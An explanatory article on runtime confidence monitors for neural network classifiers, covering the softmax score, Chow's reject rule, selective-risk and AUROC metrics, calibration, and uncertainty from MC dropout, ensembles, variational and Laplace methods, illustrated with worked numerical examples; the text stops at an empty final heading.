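# Uncertainty estimates and surrogate models as runtime monitors of neural networks

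## What does a low-confidence monitor do, and how is it judged?

A neural network that classifies images returns a class for every image, even one its training did not prepare it for. A runtime monitor is a second component that scores each prediction while the system is in use and decides whether the rest of the system may act on it. If not, the system takes some other action, called the fallback. A low-confidence monitor bases its decision on a single confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Some authors instead use an uncertainty score, which should be lower when the prediction is more likely to be right. Software engineers often call the monitor a "supervisor", and machine-learning researchers study the same arrangement as "selective classification" or "classification with a reject option".

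Low-confidence monitoring belongs to fault tolerance, a branch of engineering in which engineers assume errors will happen and try to stop them from causing accidents. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain why the usual pre-release checks are not enough for neural networks. A network learns from examples, so nobody writes a full specification for it, and nobody can test it on every input it may receive. Its output scores can also be high when its answer is wrong, so a monitor that relies on those scores can miss the error.

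### From input to fallback

Take a photograph of a traffic sign. The network's last layer computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest value. The simplest monitor uses that value, 0.67, as its confidence score, usually called the softmax score, and compares it with a threshold, say 0.9. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system accepts the prediction. Here 0.67 is below the threshold, so the system discards the prediction and uses its fallback.

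The fallback depends on the application. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, suggest that a car stop at the side of the street and that a photo service hand the image to a person. For robots, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, add the option of switching to a less capable but safer control system.

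Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established the softmax score as the standard error detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers on three image collections and measured how well the softmax score alone separated the test images each classifier got right from those it got wrong. When one right and one wrong prediction were picked at random, the right one had the higher score 97% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), and 87% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Chance would give 50%. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls the score the canonical baseline.

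The same experiments showed that the softmax score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Wrong predictions had an average score of 86% on the digits, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average score was 91%, higher than for the real digits it misread. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because most real digits scored even higher. They attributed the high scores partly to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the output. In the traffic-sign example, doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top score from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes.

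### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network can be wrong because the input is ambiguous or because the network has not learned enough. Weiss and Tonella illustrate both with handwritten digits. One image could be a 1 or a 4, and no one can tell which the writer meant. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It lies in the data, so no model can remove it. Two other images, a 4 on a disturbed background and the Roman numeral IV, are easy for a person to read as 4, but a network may well get them wrong if its training images included nothing similar. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

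Weiss and Tonella grant that perfect training would eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but they think such training is impossible in most applications, since nobody can collect examples of every road in all lighting conditions. They mention a self-driving car that hit an overturned truck, probably because overturned trucks were rare in its training data.

A monitor has to raise the alarm in both situations, but the softmax score is better suited to the scrawl than to the Roman numeral. A well-trained network splits its probability between 1 and 4 for the scrawl, which lowers the top score. The formula doesn't force a low score for the Roman numeral, because the ten probabilities must add up to one whatever the picture shows. The top score can be high even when the picture shows nothing at all, as in the result with random noise. MC dropout (repeated predictions with randomly chosen units switched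 off) and deep ensembles (several separately trained networks) are attempts to address this problem.

### Chow's rule

How sure is sure enough? That depends on what an error costs compared with a rejection. Let a wrong accepted prediction cost 1, a rejection cost *d* and a right accepted prediction nothing. If the prediction has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 1 − *p* on average, while rejecting it costs *d* for certain. Rejection is cheaper when 1 − *p* > *d*, that is, when

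$$p < 1 - d.$$

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as referring the patient to a specialist, then *d* = 0.1 and the system should refer every case where the most likely diagnosis has a probability below 0.9. If a referral is more than half as bad as an error, a two-class system should never refer, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who set it out for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In practice, *d* is hard to set. Few hospitals, for example, could say how many hours of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumor. Two other versions of the problem don't require *d*. One caps the error rate among accepted predictions and accepts as many as possible under the cap. The other fixes the share of inputs to accept and minimizes the errors among them. Franc, Prusa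 and Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that the best strategy has the same form in all three versions, which is to reject an input whenever its expected loss exceeds a cut-off. Only the value of the cut-off changes, and finding it from data is a separate problem.

The other difficulty is that the rule needs *p*, the true probability of being right, and a monitor has only an estimate of it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that with faulty estimates Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. An error in the estimate does harm only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example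 of a rejection cost of 0.2, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both lie above the threshold of 0.8.

### A worked example

Ten predictions, sorted by confidence, are enough to illustrate all the common measures. The fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. For each row, the last two columns give the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it.

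| | Confidence | Prediction | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.94 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.89 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

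The acceptance rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of inputs whose predictions the monitor accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. In the example, seven of the ten predictions are correct, so accuracy without a monitor is 70%. A threshold of 0.75 sends the last three predictions to the fallback. Two of them are errors, and the other, at 0.60, is correct, so rejecting it is a false alarm. Six of the seven accepted predictions are correct, which raises accuracy to 86%. The monitor still accepts the error at 0.94, and to catch it, the monitor would have to reject three more correct predictions.

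Real monitors can do better than this. On a dataset of European traffic signs, Weiss and Tonella's classifier was correct 81% of the time. They set a threshold on the softmax score that rejected about a tenth of the correct predictions on validation data. On the test images, the monitor accepted 75% of the inputs, and 97% of the accepted predictions were correct.

Chow's rule does worse on the ten predictions than referring all of them would, because the confidence scores are too high. With *d* = 0.1, the rule refers every prediction with a confidence below 0.9, which means five referrals and five accepted predictions, one of them wrong. The total cost is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, compared with 3 for having no monitor and 1 for referring all ten. The average confidence over the ten predictions is 83%, but their accuracy is only 70%. The five accepted predictions have an average confidence of 95%,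 but only four of them are right. If their scores had been 80%, the rule would have referred them too. Ten cases are too few to draw conclusions about any real network, but the calculation works the same way for larger samples.

### Measures that cover every threshold

A single threshold gives one pair of numbers, and which of two monitors does better may depend on the threshold. Researchers therefore plot selective risk against the acceptance rate for every possible threshold. In the example, this risk-acceptance curve (usually called the "risk-coverage curve" in the literature) stays at zero up to an acceptance rate of 30%, jumps to 25%, falls to 14% at an acceptance rate of 70% and ends at 30%. The curve can fall because, once the monitor has accepted an error, each further correct prediction it accepts lowers the selective risk.

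The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a discrete form, the average of the selective risks in the last column of the table, which is 0.153 here. A score unrelated to correctness would have an AURC of 0.30 on average, equal to the overall error rate. A perfect score would rank all seven correct predictions first, giving an AURC of 0.065.

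That perfect ordering serves as a benchmark. If a network has accuracy *a*, the ideal monitor accepts only correct predictions up to an acceptance rate of *a*. At any higher acceptance rate *c*, the accuracy on accepted inputs is *a*/*c*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure a monitor's distance from this ideal and split that distance into parts. One part comes from bad ordering, which a better score can fix. Another comes from inputs such as the scrawl between 1 and 4, where no score can predict which guesses will be right, so a real monitor may be unable to get close to the ideal.

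The plain area falls whenever the monitored network becomes more accurate, even if the monitor sorts no better. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* therefore reports only the excess over the perfect ordering, which is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 in the example. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the excess too, because the area gives far too much weight to errors with high confidence. In the example, the single error at 0.94 accounts for 0.110 of the 0.153, because it enters every average from the fourth row down, including those over only a few predictions. It would account for 0.293 if it were in first place.

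The alternative from Traub and colleagues divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. An error then gains weight in even steps as it moves up the list, from 0.07 in fourth place to 0.10 in first. The result is the average risk that an input leads to an undetected error. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the new measure changed the ranking on five of them, so the choice of measure can determine which method ranks first in a benchmark.

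Neither version takes account of how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that the usual area gives two systems the same value if their errors sit at the same places in the list, even if one system's errors are far more serious. Weiss and Tonella's combined measure, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the accuracy on accepted inputs, has a related weakness. It gives 0.77 for the monitor that rejects the lowest three predictions and 0.82 for accepting everything, but these scores are no guide for someone for whom an error is ten times as bad as a referral.

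The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Three right predictions score above the error at 0.94, six above the error at 0.70, and all seven above the error at 0.55, so 16 pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. A tie counts as half a pair, as in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), so a score that is the same for every input gets exactly 0.5.

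AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how often the network errs, which makes it convenient but occasionally misleading. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe how it can mislead when a confidence method changes how the network trains. If the change makes the network worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, AUROC rises and the worse system looks better. Comparing monitors on AUROC alone is therefore safe only when they all judge the same set of predictions.

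When errors are rare, many alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an AUROC of 97% and was wrong on only 1.7% of the images. For such cases they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of real errors among the alarms, averaged over thresholds. It was 48%, so on average roughly half the alarms were false.

### Calibration is not ranking

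A score is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of being right: of all predictions with a score of 80%, 80% are right. Researchers usually test this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

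On small samples, the error depends a good deal on how we choose to group the predictions. If we split the ten predictions into those at 0.9 or above and those below, the gaps are 0.152 and 0.108, and the error is 0.13. If we use groups 0.1 wide instead, some groups hold a single prediction, and the error is 0.27.

A network can be perfectly calibrated and still useless to a monitor. Suppose it gave a confidence of 0.70 to each of the ten predictions. Seven of the ten are right, so the calibration error is zero, but every threshold accepts all ten or none, and AUROC is 0.5. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, gives an extreme case. With four equally common classes, a model that always gives each class 25% is perfectly calibrated, even though its output doesn't depend on the input. A poorly calibrated network can also be useful to a monitor. Halving the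 ten original confidences lowers their average to 41.5%, far below the 70% accuracy, but doesn't change their order. AUROC is still 16/21, and half the old threshold rejects the same predictions.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) concludes that only the relative order of the scores affects how many errors a monitor can find, while their absolute values only move the threshold. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, largely supports this. It divides all logits by one constant, chosen so that the confidences fit the observed accuracy. With two classes this cannot change the order. With more classes it can reorder some inputs, as Rabanser and Papernot note, but not by much. They tried it on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different size, and each time the calibration error fell while the distance from the ideal curve hardly changed. Ensembles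 of five networks, which do reorder the predictions, reduced that distance the most. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains how averaging several models can even affect calibration and ordering in opposite ways. The average moves confidences toward the middle of the range, which may hurt calibration, but it also reduces the confidence of any one model's confident mistakes, which may improve the ordering.

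Whether a monitor needs calibrated scores depends on how people use them. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a team that wants to reject 20% of cases, or to keep errors among accepted cases below 5%, can find the threshold on validation data and never needs calibrated scores. That seems right as long as the inputs in use resemble the validation data. Someone who computes the threshold from the costs of errors and rejections, as Chow's rule does, needs scores near the threshold to be calibrated. A doctor who acts on a displayed confidence of "90%" also needs that number to be accurate.

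### What the monitor can read

Monitors also differ in how much access they need, and some require the network's internals. Rahman and colleagues describe monitors that store the patterns of activity in hidden layers during training and raise an alarm when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. A company that rents a model through an online interface cannot see the hidden layers, but it can use the softmax score, which needs only the output, if the vendor returns probabilities as well as an answer.

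Other monitors need only the training data. They learn what ordinary inputs look like and reject unusual ones without using the network they monitor. Such a monitor gives an input the same score whether the network is good or bad, and it misses errors on ordinary inputs. Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, because a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. They prefer to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, and Jaeger and colleagues want the same whenever there is a classifier whose errors can be counted.

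When the monitored network offers no usable confidence score, a second network, called a surrogate model, can supply one, either as an error predictor or as a stand-in. To build an error predictor in the schemes that Rahman and colleagues review, engineers run the monitored network on labeled examples, record its successes and failures, and train the surrogate on that record. At runtime, both networks process each input, and the surrogate predicts whether the monitored network is wrong. A stand-in does the same task as the monitored network, and the system uses the stand-in's confidence or answer in place of the original's. Engineers also use "surrogate" for a network that replaces a slow physical simulation, and the fallback may then be to run the simulation. An error predictor needs many examples of the monitored network's failures, which are scarce if that network is accurate. A stand-in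 doesn't need these examples, but its low scores mark the inputs that are hard for it, and the monitored network may fail on different ones.

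## How do Bayesian approximations and ensembles measure a network's uncertainty?

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Many other sets would fit the training data about as well and give nearly the same answers on similar inputs, but their answers may differ widely on an unusual input such as the Roman numeral IV. Bayesian methods and ensembles collect answers from several plausible sets of weights and lower the confidence where the answers differ.

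### The weight posterior

Bayes' rule defines how plausible each set of weights is. Write *w* for all the weights together and *D* for the training data. The prior, *p*(*w*), is the plausibility of the weights before training, usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, *p*(*D* | *w*), is the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to the correct training labels. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the total over all possible weights, gives the posterior:

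$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

To classify a new input *x*, a Bayesian network averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose there were only three possible sets of weights, A, B and C, all equally plausible before training. If they give the training labels probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For an ordinary handwritten 4, they assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 to the class 4, and the average weighted by the posterior probabilities is 0.98. For the Roman numeral, they assign 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the weighted average is only 0.62. Ordinary training would keep only A, which gives the numeral a score of 0.9.

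For a real network, nobody can compute this average exactly. Trying ten values for each of a million weights would mean evaluating 10^1,000,000 networks. The integrals have no closed-form solution because the weights act through many nonlinear layers. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a search that finds one good region can miss others.

With enough computing power, one can draw samples from something close to the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and periodically records its position. The simulation took 70,248 steps between recorded positions, and each step used the entire training set. The full run took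 as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, trained their classifiers for 200 epochs each, so the same computation would have trained about 300,000 of them. Izmailov and colleagues wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and they do not recommend theirs for practical use. Their Bayesian average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images, but not on corrupted ones.

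Practical methods replace the integral with an average over a few networks or with a simple formula. They differ mainly in how they obtain those networks.

### MC dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero for each training example, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network *T* times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Training does not change, so the method works on any network already trained with dropout.

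Switching off units at random amounts to drawing a network at random. If *M* is a layer's trained weight matrix and *p* the dropout rate, each pass uses the matrix

$$W = M \cdot \text{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_K), \qquad z_j = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1.$$

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout in effect fits this random matrix to the Bayesian posterior of a deep Gaussian process (a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions). The fit is only the best available within a narrow family of distributions, each consisting of one set of trained weights with some columns switched on or off.

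For regression, where the network predicts a number, they measure uncertainty as the variance of the *T* outputs plus a constant for the noise in the data. Weiss and Tonella point out that a monitor can ignore this constant. It is the same for every input, so it does not change how the inputs rank by uncertainty.

In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of a 1 in steps to produce twelve images. Their digit classifier classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the scores from 100 passes varied widely, but a single pass could give class 5 a score near 1, and a monitor using only that pass would have accepted the answer.

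In another experiment, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict values far outside the training period. The predictions were wrong with or without dropout at test time, but with dropout the spread of predictions across passes signaled uncertainty, while the ordinary network gave no such warning. The size of the spread depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The spread kept increasing with distance from the data for ReLU, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded for tanh, whose output levels off. The uncertainty estimate far from the data therefore partly reflects a design choice that engineers usually make for other reasons.

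MC dropout requires repeated computation at runtime. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but a small device may have to run them one after another. Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier applied dropout only just before the last fully connected layer, so the earlier layers would need to run only once per image. The monitor also needs to control dropout inside the network, which an online interface normally does not allow.

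### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks separately on the same task and average their predicted probabilities. All the networks have the same design and use the whole training set. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, but this is enough for training to arrive at different solutions.

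An older way to make the members differ is to train each one on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. The usual resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally benefit from more data. The ensemble method also includes optional adversarial training, which adds inputs slightly altered to increase the network's loss. This helped on some data sets and made little difference on others.

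They recommend five networks as a default. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, two had 20.5%, five had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%. Going from five networks to ten therefore lowered the error rate by less than half a percentage point. Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much computation to train and run, but they can be trained on separate machines because each is trained independently.

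### Variational methods

Variational methods replace each weight with a bell curve. Training adjusts the center and width of every curve, so a network of the same size has twice as many parameters. If *q* is the resulting distribution over weights, training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] + \text{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right).$$

The first term is small when networks drawn from *q* fit the data. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much *q* differs from the prior and keeps the curves from shrinking to single points. At runtime, the system draws several sets of weights from *q*, runs the input through each and averages the results.

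In theory, a variational network follows Bayes' rule more closely than an ensemble does, but it is harder to get working. Weiss and Tonella built such networks with a technique called Flipout. On traffic signs, some training runs never reached a useful accuracy, and they had to repeat the training to get one network they could compare with the others. Variational networks also require choosing a prior for weights that have no individual meaning. Izmailov and colleagues computed a near-exact posterior average and found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to it than those of standard variational networks.

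### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Let *w*\* be its weights and *L* its training loss, summed over all examples and including the usual penalty on large weights. With the standard classification loss, exp(−*L*) is proportional to the posterior. Near *w*\*, where the loss is at a minimum, a quadratic function approximates *L*:

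$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\,(w - w^*)$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve, so the approximate posterior is a normal distribution with center *w*\* and covariance *H*⁻¹. A single weight with a second derivative of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, while one with a second derivative of 1 has a standard deviation of 1. The data constrain the first weight much more tightly because a small change to it worsens the fit more.

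The difficulty is the size of the Hessian *H*, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) recommends two simplifications as a default: applying the method only to the last layer, with all earlier weights fixed, and building the matrix from two much smaller ones. For a last layer with 512 inputs and ten classes, the full matrix has about 26 million entries, while the two small ones have about 262,000 in total. In the paper's experiments, applying the method to only the last layer of a well-trained network usually worked better than applying it to all layers.

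The last layer can also produce its score without repeated sampling. The uncertainty in its weights gives each logit a variance, which is larger when an input activates combinations of features that were rare in training. In a two-class problem with mean logit *m* and variance *v*, a standard approximation to the average probability is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

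A mean logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 with no variance and 0.79 with a variance of 10. Because the system calculates this probability directly from the mean and variance, it needs only one pass through the network. Daxberger and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation added negligible running time, whereas ensembles and variational networks took two to five times as long as a single network. Researchers are still developing the method, for example with *laplax* (2025), a software package for studying it.

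A single bell curve describes only the area around one solution and misses the others. Lowering a network's confidence also does not guarantee that it will rank inputs better. Daxberger and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from other datasets. Its average confidence on those images was 76%, which their default method lowered to 69% and a variant lowered to 56%. But the AUROC for telling those images from ordinary ones barely changed, from 92.1% to 92.2% with the default method and 92.4% with the variant. An ensemble reached 94.0%.

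The table compares the costs, with an ordinary network counted as 1.

| Method | What is random | Training | Memory | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout | which units are off | 1 | 1 | about 10 to 100 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | starting weights and data order | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Variational network | every weight | more than 1 | about 2 | several |
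| Laplace, last layer | last-layer weights | 1, plus a pass through the data | slightly over 1 | 1 |

### From samples to a score

Each method produces *T* sets of class probabilities for one input, which a monitor must reduce to a single number. There are four common ways to compute that number, where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that sample *t* gives to class *c*, and $\bar p(c)$ is the average over all samples.

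Mean softmax is the average probability of the predicted class:

$$\max_c \bar p(c)$$

The variation ratio is the share of samples whose favorite class differs from the overall prediction. If *f* of the *T* samples favor the predicted class, it is

$$1 - \frac{f}{T}.$$

Predictive entropy measures how widely the average probability spreads over the classes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p(c) \log_2 \bar p(c)$$

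It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have half each. Mutual information is the part of this entropy that comes from disagreement. To obtain it, one subtracts the average entropy of the individual samples:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which network was right, so researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. They read *I* as epistemic uncertainty, since it would vanish if more data made all the networks agree.

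The table shows an example with two classes and an ensemble of four networks. Its second column lists the probability that each network assigns to class 1.

| Image | Members | Mean softmax | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.92 |
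| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| E | 0.745, 0.745, 0.745, 0.745 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

Images B and C both have a total entropy of 1 bit. On B, every member is uncertain, so all of the entropy is aleatoric. On C, each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between members. D and E differ in the same way.

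Mutual information alone would be a poor monitor, because it is zero both for A, where the prediction is almost certainly right, and for B, where the prediction is a coin toss. The variation ratio has the same defect, assuming that all ties for B go to the same class. It is also coarse, because an ensemble of five can produce only a few distinct values, and many inputs will score zero.

Mean softmax is the natural choice for a monitor that has to catch all kinds of errors. If the average probabilities are accurate, it is the chance that the prediction is right, which is the quantity Chow's rule requires. Predictive entropy ranks inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but the order can differ when there are more. For example, an input with probabilities of 55% and 45% for two classes has an entropy of 0.99 bits. An input with 60% for one class and 10% for each of four others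 has a higher entropy, 1.77 bits, even though its predicted class is more likely to be right.

Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to do about a doubtful input. It makes sense to send the Roman numeral to a person, but not the scrawl between 1 and 4. Mutual information can also help engineers choose which new examples to label, because labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) uses a similar split to find informative training points.

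### Scores for numerical predictions

A network that predicts a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, has no softmax score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give each network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train it to minimize

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A large variance makes an error cheaper through the second term, but it costs something through the first. The loss is therefore lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error for inputs of that kind. The variance of an ensemble of *M* such networks, with average prediction μ\*, is the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means:

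$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

If three networks predict distances of 20, 21 and 25 meters, each with a variance of 1, the average prediction is 22 meters. The mean of the variances is 1 and the variance of the means is 4.67, so the total variance is 5.67 and the standard deviation is 2.4 meters. Weiss and Tonella also describe a simpler score that averages only the variances. In this example it would be 1, because it leaves out the disagreement between the networks, which makes up most of the total variance.

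Dropping the other term can also be harmful. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on twenty noisy points from a cubic curve. Measuring uncertainty only by the spread of the five predicted means gave a worse result than having the networks learn a variance as well. Networks can agree closely on a mean even when individual measurements scatter widely around it.

Reducing the ensemble's predictions to one mean and one variance loses some information. If half the networks predict 20 meters and the other half 40, the combined prediction is 30 meters, a distance to which none of them assigns a high probability. The large variance should trigger the alarm, but the fallback should not rely on the 30-meter estimate.

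### Does dropout measure what is unknown?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband argued that the spread of MC dropout's predictions does not, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimizes a loss averaged over the training set. Copying every example a thousand times does not change the average, so it does not change the best weights. The engineer sets the dropout rate by hand, so it also stays the same, and so does the spread of the predictions.

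A Bayesian posterior, by contrast, generally narrows as data accumulate. After one head and one tail, someone who began with no opinion about a coin should put its chance of heads at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. After a hundred of each, the estimate is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.035. Osband and colleagues concede that their example with copied data is "somewhat contrived", but it is meant to show that a method which treats one observation and a thousand alike cannot be measuring how much evidence there is.

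Gal, Hron and Kendall had already replied to this objection in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). They agree that the dropout rate should fall as data accumulate, and they let training choose it. Replacing dropout's on-or-off switches with nearly equivalent smooth ones lets ordinary gradient methods adjust the rate. Their loss contains a term that pushes the rate toward 0.5, but the term's weight is divided by the number of examples, so the data increasingly outweigh it.

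They tested this on points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. The learned rates were close to 0.5 in every layer with ten points, and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty also fell with more points, and the noise estimate approached its true value of 1. Osband and colleagues answer that learned rates improve the approximation in the long run, but don't guarantee how quickly it improves or how close it gets to the exact posterior.

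The objection is more serious for agents that decide where to explore, which are Osband's own subject, than for a monitor. If the spread is too large by the same factor on every input, only the monitor's threshold has to change. A monitor does need dropout to give a larger spread where the training data were sparse, and the proof does not settle whether it does. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) warns that dropout can misjudge uncertainty far from the training data, because its random masks do not cover the possible weights well enough.

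The Laplace approximation uses a loss summed over examples, so doubling the data by copying every example roughly doubles the curvature and halves the variance. The members of a plain deep ensemble, like a dropout network, minimize an average loss, so copying the data does not bring them closer together if the length of training stays the same.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate networks is the true model and puts more and more weight on the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble always combines its members with equal weight, which may be an advantage when none of them is the true model.

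Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average well. Each member sits at or near a different peak of the posterior, so five members represent five different explanations of the data, whereas a variational or Laplace approximation typically represents many slight variations on one explanation. A comparison with near-exact sampling partly supports their argument. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of ensembles were closer to those from sampling than the predictions of standard variational networks were, but still noticeably different.

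Osband and colleagues raise the more practical objection that an ensemble has no proper prior. Training makes the members agree on the data without ensuring that they disagree elsewhere. In a game where an agent has never received a reward, all members may learn to predict zero for every situation, including those the agent has never encountered. They propose adding a fixed random network to each member. Training then adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, the random networks still differ, and so do the predictions. They proved that this produces exact samples from the posterior for linear models with normally distributed noise, provided that suitable noise is added to the training targets.

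An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar input only if its members give different outputs for it. For a monitor, this matters more than whether the method is called Bayesian.

### Errors that the members share

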